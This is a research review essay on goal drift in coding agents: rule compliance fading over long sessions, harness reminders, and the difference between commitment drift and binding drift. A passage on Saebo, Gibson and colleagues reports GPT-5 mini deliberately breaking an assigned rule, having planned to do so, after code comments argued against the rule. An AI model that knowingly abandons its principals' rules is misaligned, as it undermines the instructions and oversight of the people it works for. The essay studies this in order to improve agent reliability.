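Coding agents usually read a file of standing rules at the start of a session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Code followed a simple rule to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. Software checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. There was no detectable difference in how well Claude Code followed the rule based on the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule, the number of files, or the presence of a contradictory rule in another file.

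The agent's odds of following the rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent with an 80% chance of complying on its first function would have a 64% chance on its fifteenth.

The decline was much less regular than that. On one task there was no steady trend, while on another the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function, so some agents may never have adopted the rule. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but it stayed high in page and layout files. McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so the finding needs to be replicated.

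McMillan recommends having the harness repeat the rule during the session, but didn't test this. The sessions also measured whether agents followed a rule about how to do the work, so an agent that forgets the comment may still be building what the user wanted.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) offers one explanation of why some rules fade sooner than others. According to the paper, rules about what to do last longer because each time the agent follows one, it adds an example to the record, while following a rule about what not to do adds no example. But McMillan's rule told the agent to do something, and compliance still fell on some tasks.

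*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that uses reminders to counter this kind of fading. Its harness looks for eight situations, such as when the agent tries to finish with items left on its to-do list, reads five files in a row, or gives up after a failed edit. When it finds one, it adds a short message just before the model's next decision. The harness repeats a reminder about unfinished items at most twice and one about an error at most three times, because agents began to ignore messages that appeared on every turn.

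Bui reports that instructions regularly lost their influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and that reminders fixed the resulting failures. This report is based on experience, and it gives no compliance rates or comparison with runs without reminders. The *OPRD* experiments measured a small benefit from similar messages. Many of OpenDev's messages also list the unfinished work or explain how to recover from an error, so any benefit may come from that information.

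OpenDev sends its reminders as user messages, which Bui found agents followed more often than system messages. An experiment by Menon and colleagues may help explain why. When a user message contradicted the goal in the system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. A mistaken reminder sent as a user message could therefore pull an agent away from its goal.

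*ContextEcho* (2026) gives some support for reminding an agent just before a decision. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 in long coding sessions, but it measured whether the model kept its assigned persona, so the results may not apply to task goals. The effect of restating the goal had largely faded 51 to 120 messages later, while an instruction with a worked demonstration kept its effect. Stating the instruction at the start and again just before the test raised the score by 1.45 points compared with no reminder, and by 0.99 compared with an irrelevant exchange about unit conversion. The lasting effect of the demonstration also fits the idea that agents continue patterns they find in the record.

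Some agents break rules they haven't forgotten, and a reminder may do little for them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that favoured speed, convenience or usefulness over security or privacy, and put comments in the code that argued against those rules. GPT-5 mini was told to save time by reusing an earlier login check instead of running a new one. By the ninth of 12 tasks, it broke this rule in every run, and a model that reviewed the runs found that it had planned to. Agents told to favour security instead rarely drifted from their rule.

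### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides goal drift into two kinds of failure. In commitment drift, the agent stops pursuing the goal. In binding drift, it still pursues the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to.

Suppose a website has separate logins for customers and staff, and a user asks an agent to make the customer login refuse empty passwords. If the agent redesigns the account pages instead, that is commitment drift. If it still tries to make "the login" refuse empty passwords but edits the staff login, that is binding drift. The reminder "Your goal is to make the login refuse empty passwords" might help with commitment drift, but an agent with binding drift would agree with it and keep editing the wrong file, because the reminder doesn't specify which login.

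Arjmandi proposes countering commitment drift by keeping the plan outside the model, where software can enforce it. To counter binding drift, the harness would show each goal next to the thing it refers to, in the same place in every prompt. In the login example, it would show the goal with the name of the customer login file.

Arjmandi tested the two repairs with agents playing puzzle games. Removing the stored plan raised the rate at which agents abandoned the plan from 0 to 1, the maximum, while binding errors stayed at 0. The increase is less informative than it sounds, because agents without the store were scored on whether they followed a plan they never saw. The software still worked out the plan that the full system would have followed, but kept it hidden from them.

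The experiment also never produced binding drift. Removing the display that paired goals with objects did not change the drift scores, because other software already checked which object each action had hit. The main comparison used one game and three runs per version, and no agent completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs. Distinguishing between these failures is useful for diagnosing an agent's mistakes, but there is still little evidence that each one needs its own fix.

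### Reminding and asking

A reminder gives the agent its goal, while a question such as "What is your goal, and does your next step serve it?" requires the agent to find the goal and compare it with its work. The question could therefore reveal a misunderstanding that a reminder would not. It could also make drift worse, because an agent that has drifted may answer with the wrong goal, and that answer adds to the text supporting the wrong goal.

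Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goal, but only at the end of a run, as a second measure of drift. In the hardest setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its assigned one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. The answers matched the drift scores well, so for those models the question could have served as a warning, but it came too late to change what the agent did.

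Dongre and colleagues came closer to testing self-checks in a second experiment, where models rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user made requests that conflicted with the original rules. The prompt included an instruction to verify every rule before each reply, whether or not the model also received reminders, so the comparison can't show whether checking helped. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit twice despite this instruction and returned to it after a reminder. A standing instruction to check therefore isn't always enough, though one example can't show that reminders work better than checks.

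There are hints that having an agent put a rule in its own words might help. In McMillan's study, the agent mentioned the rule without being asked in 112 of 1,150 sessions. In those sessions, 72.0% of functions followed the rule, compared with 62.8% in the others. But the agent may have mentioned the rule because it was already more likely to follow it, and asking it to mention the rule might not have the same effect. The purchasing agent in Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiment also did better with a status list it wrote itself than with an accurate one it only read, though the list tracked steps and not the overall goal.

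Shen and colleagues trained a steering model to counter goal drift, which they describe as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. Their work doesn't settle whether questions and reminders keep an agent on its goal, because they measured the quality of the agent's answers and didn't compare questions with reminders.

The inherited trading runs would suit a direct test of questions and reminders, because many current models fail to recover from them. At the start of each quarter, one group of agents would read a restatement of the goal, a second would have to state the goal, and a third would have to list any holdings that conflict with it. A fourth would receive only the word "Continue". Researchers would score each agent on the stocks it owned at the end.
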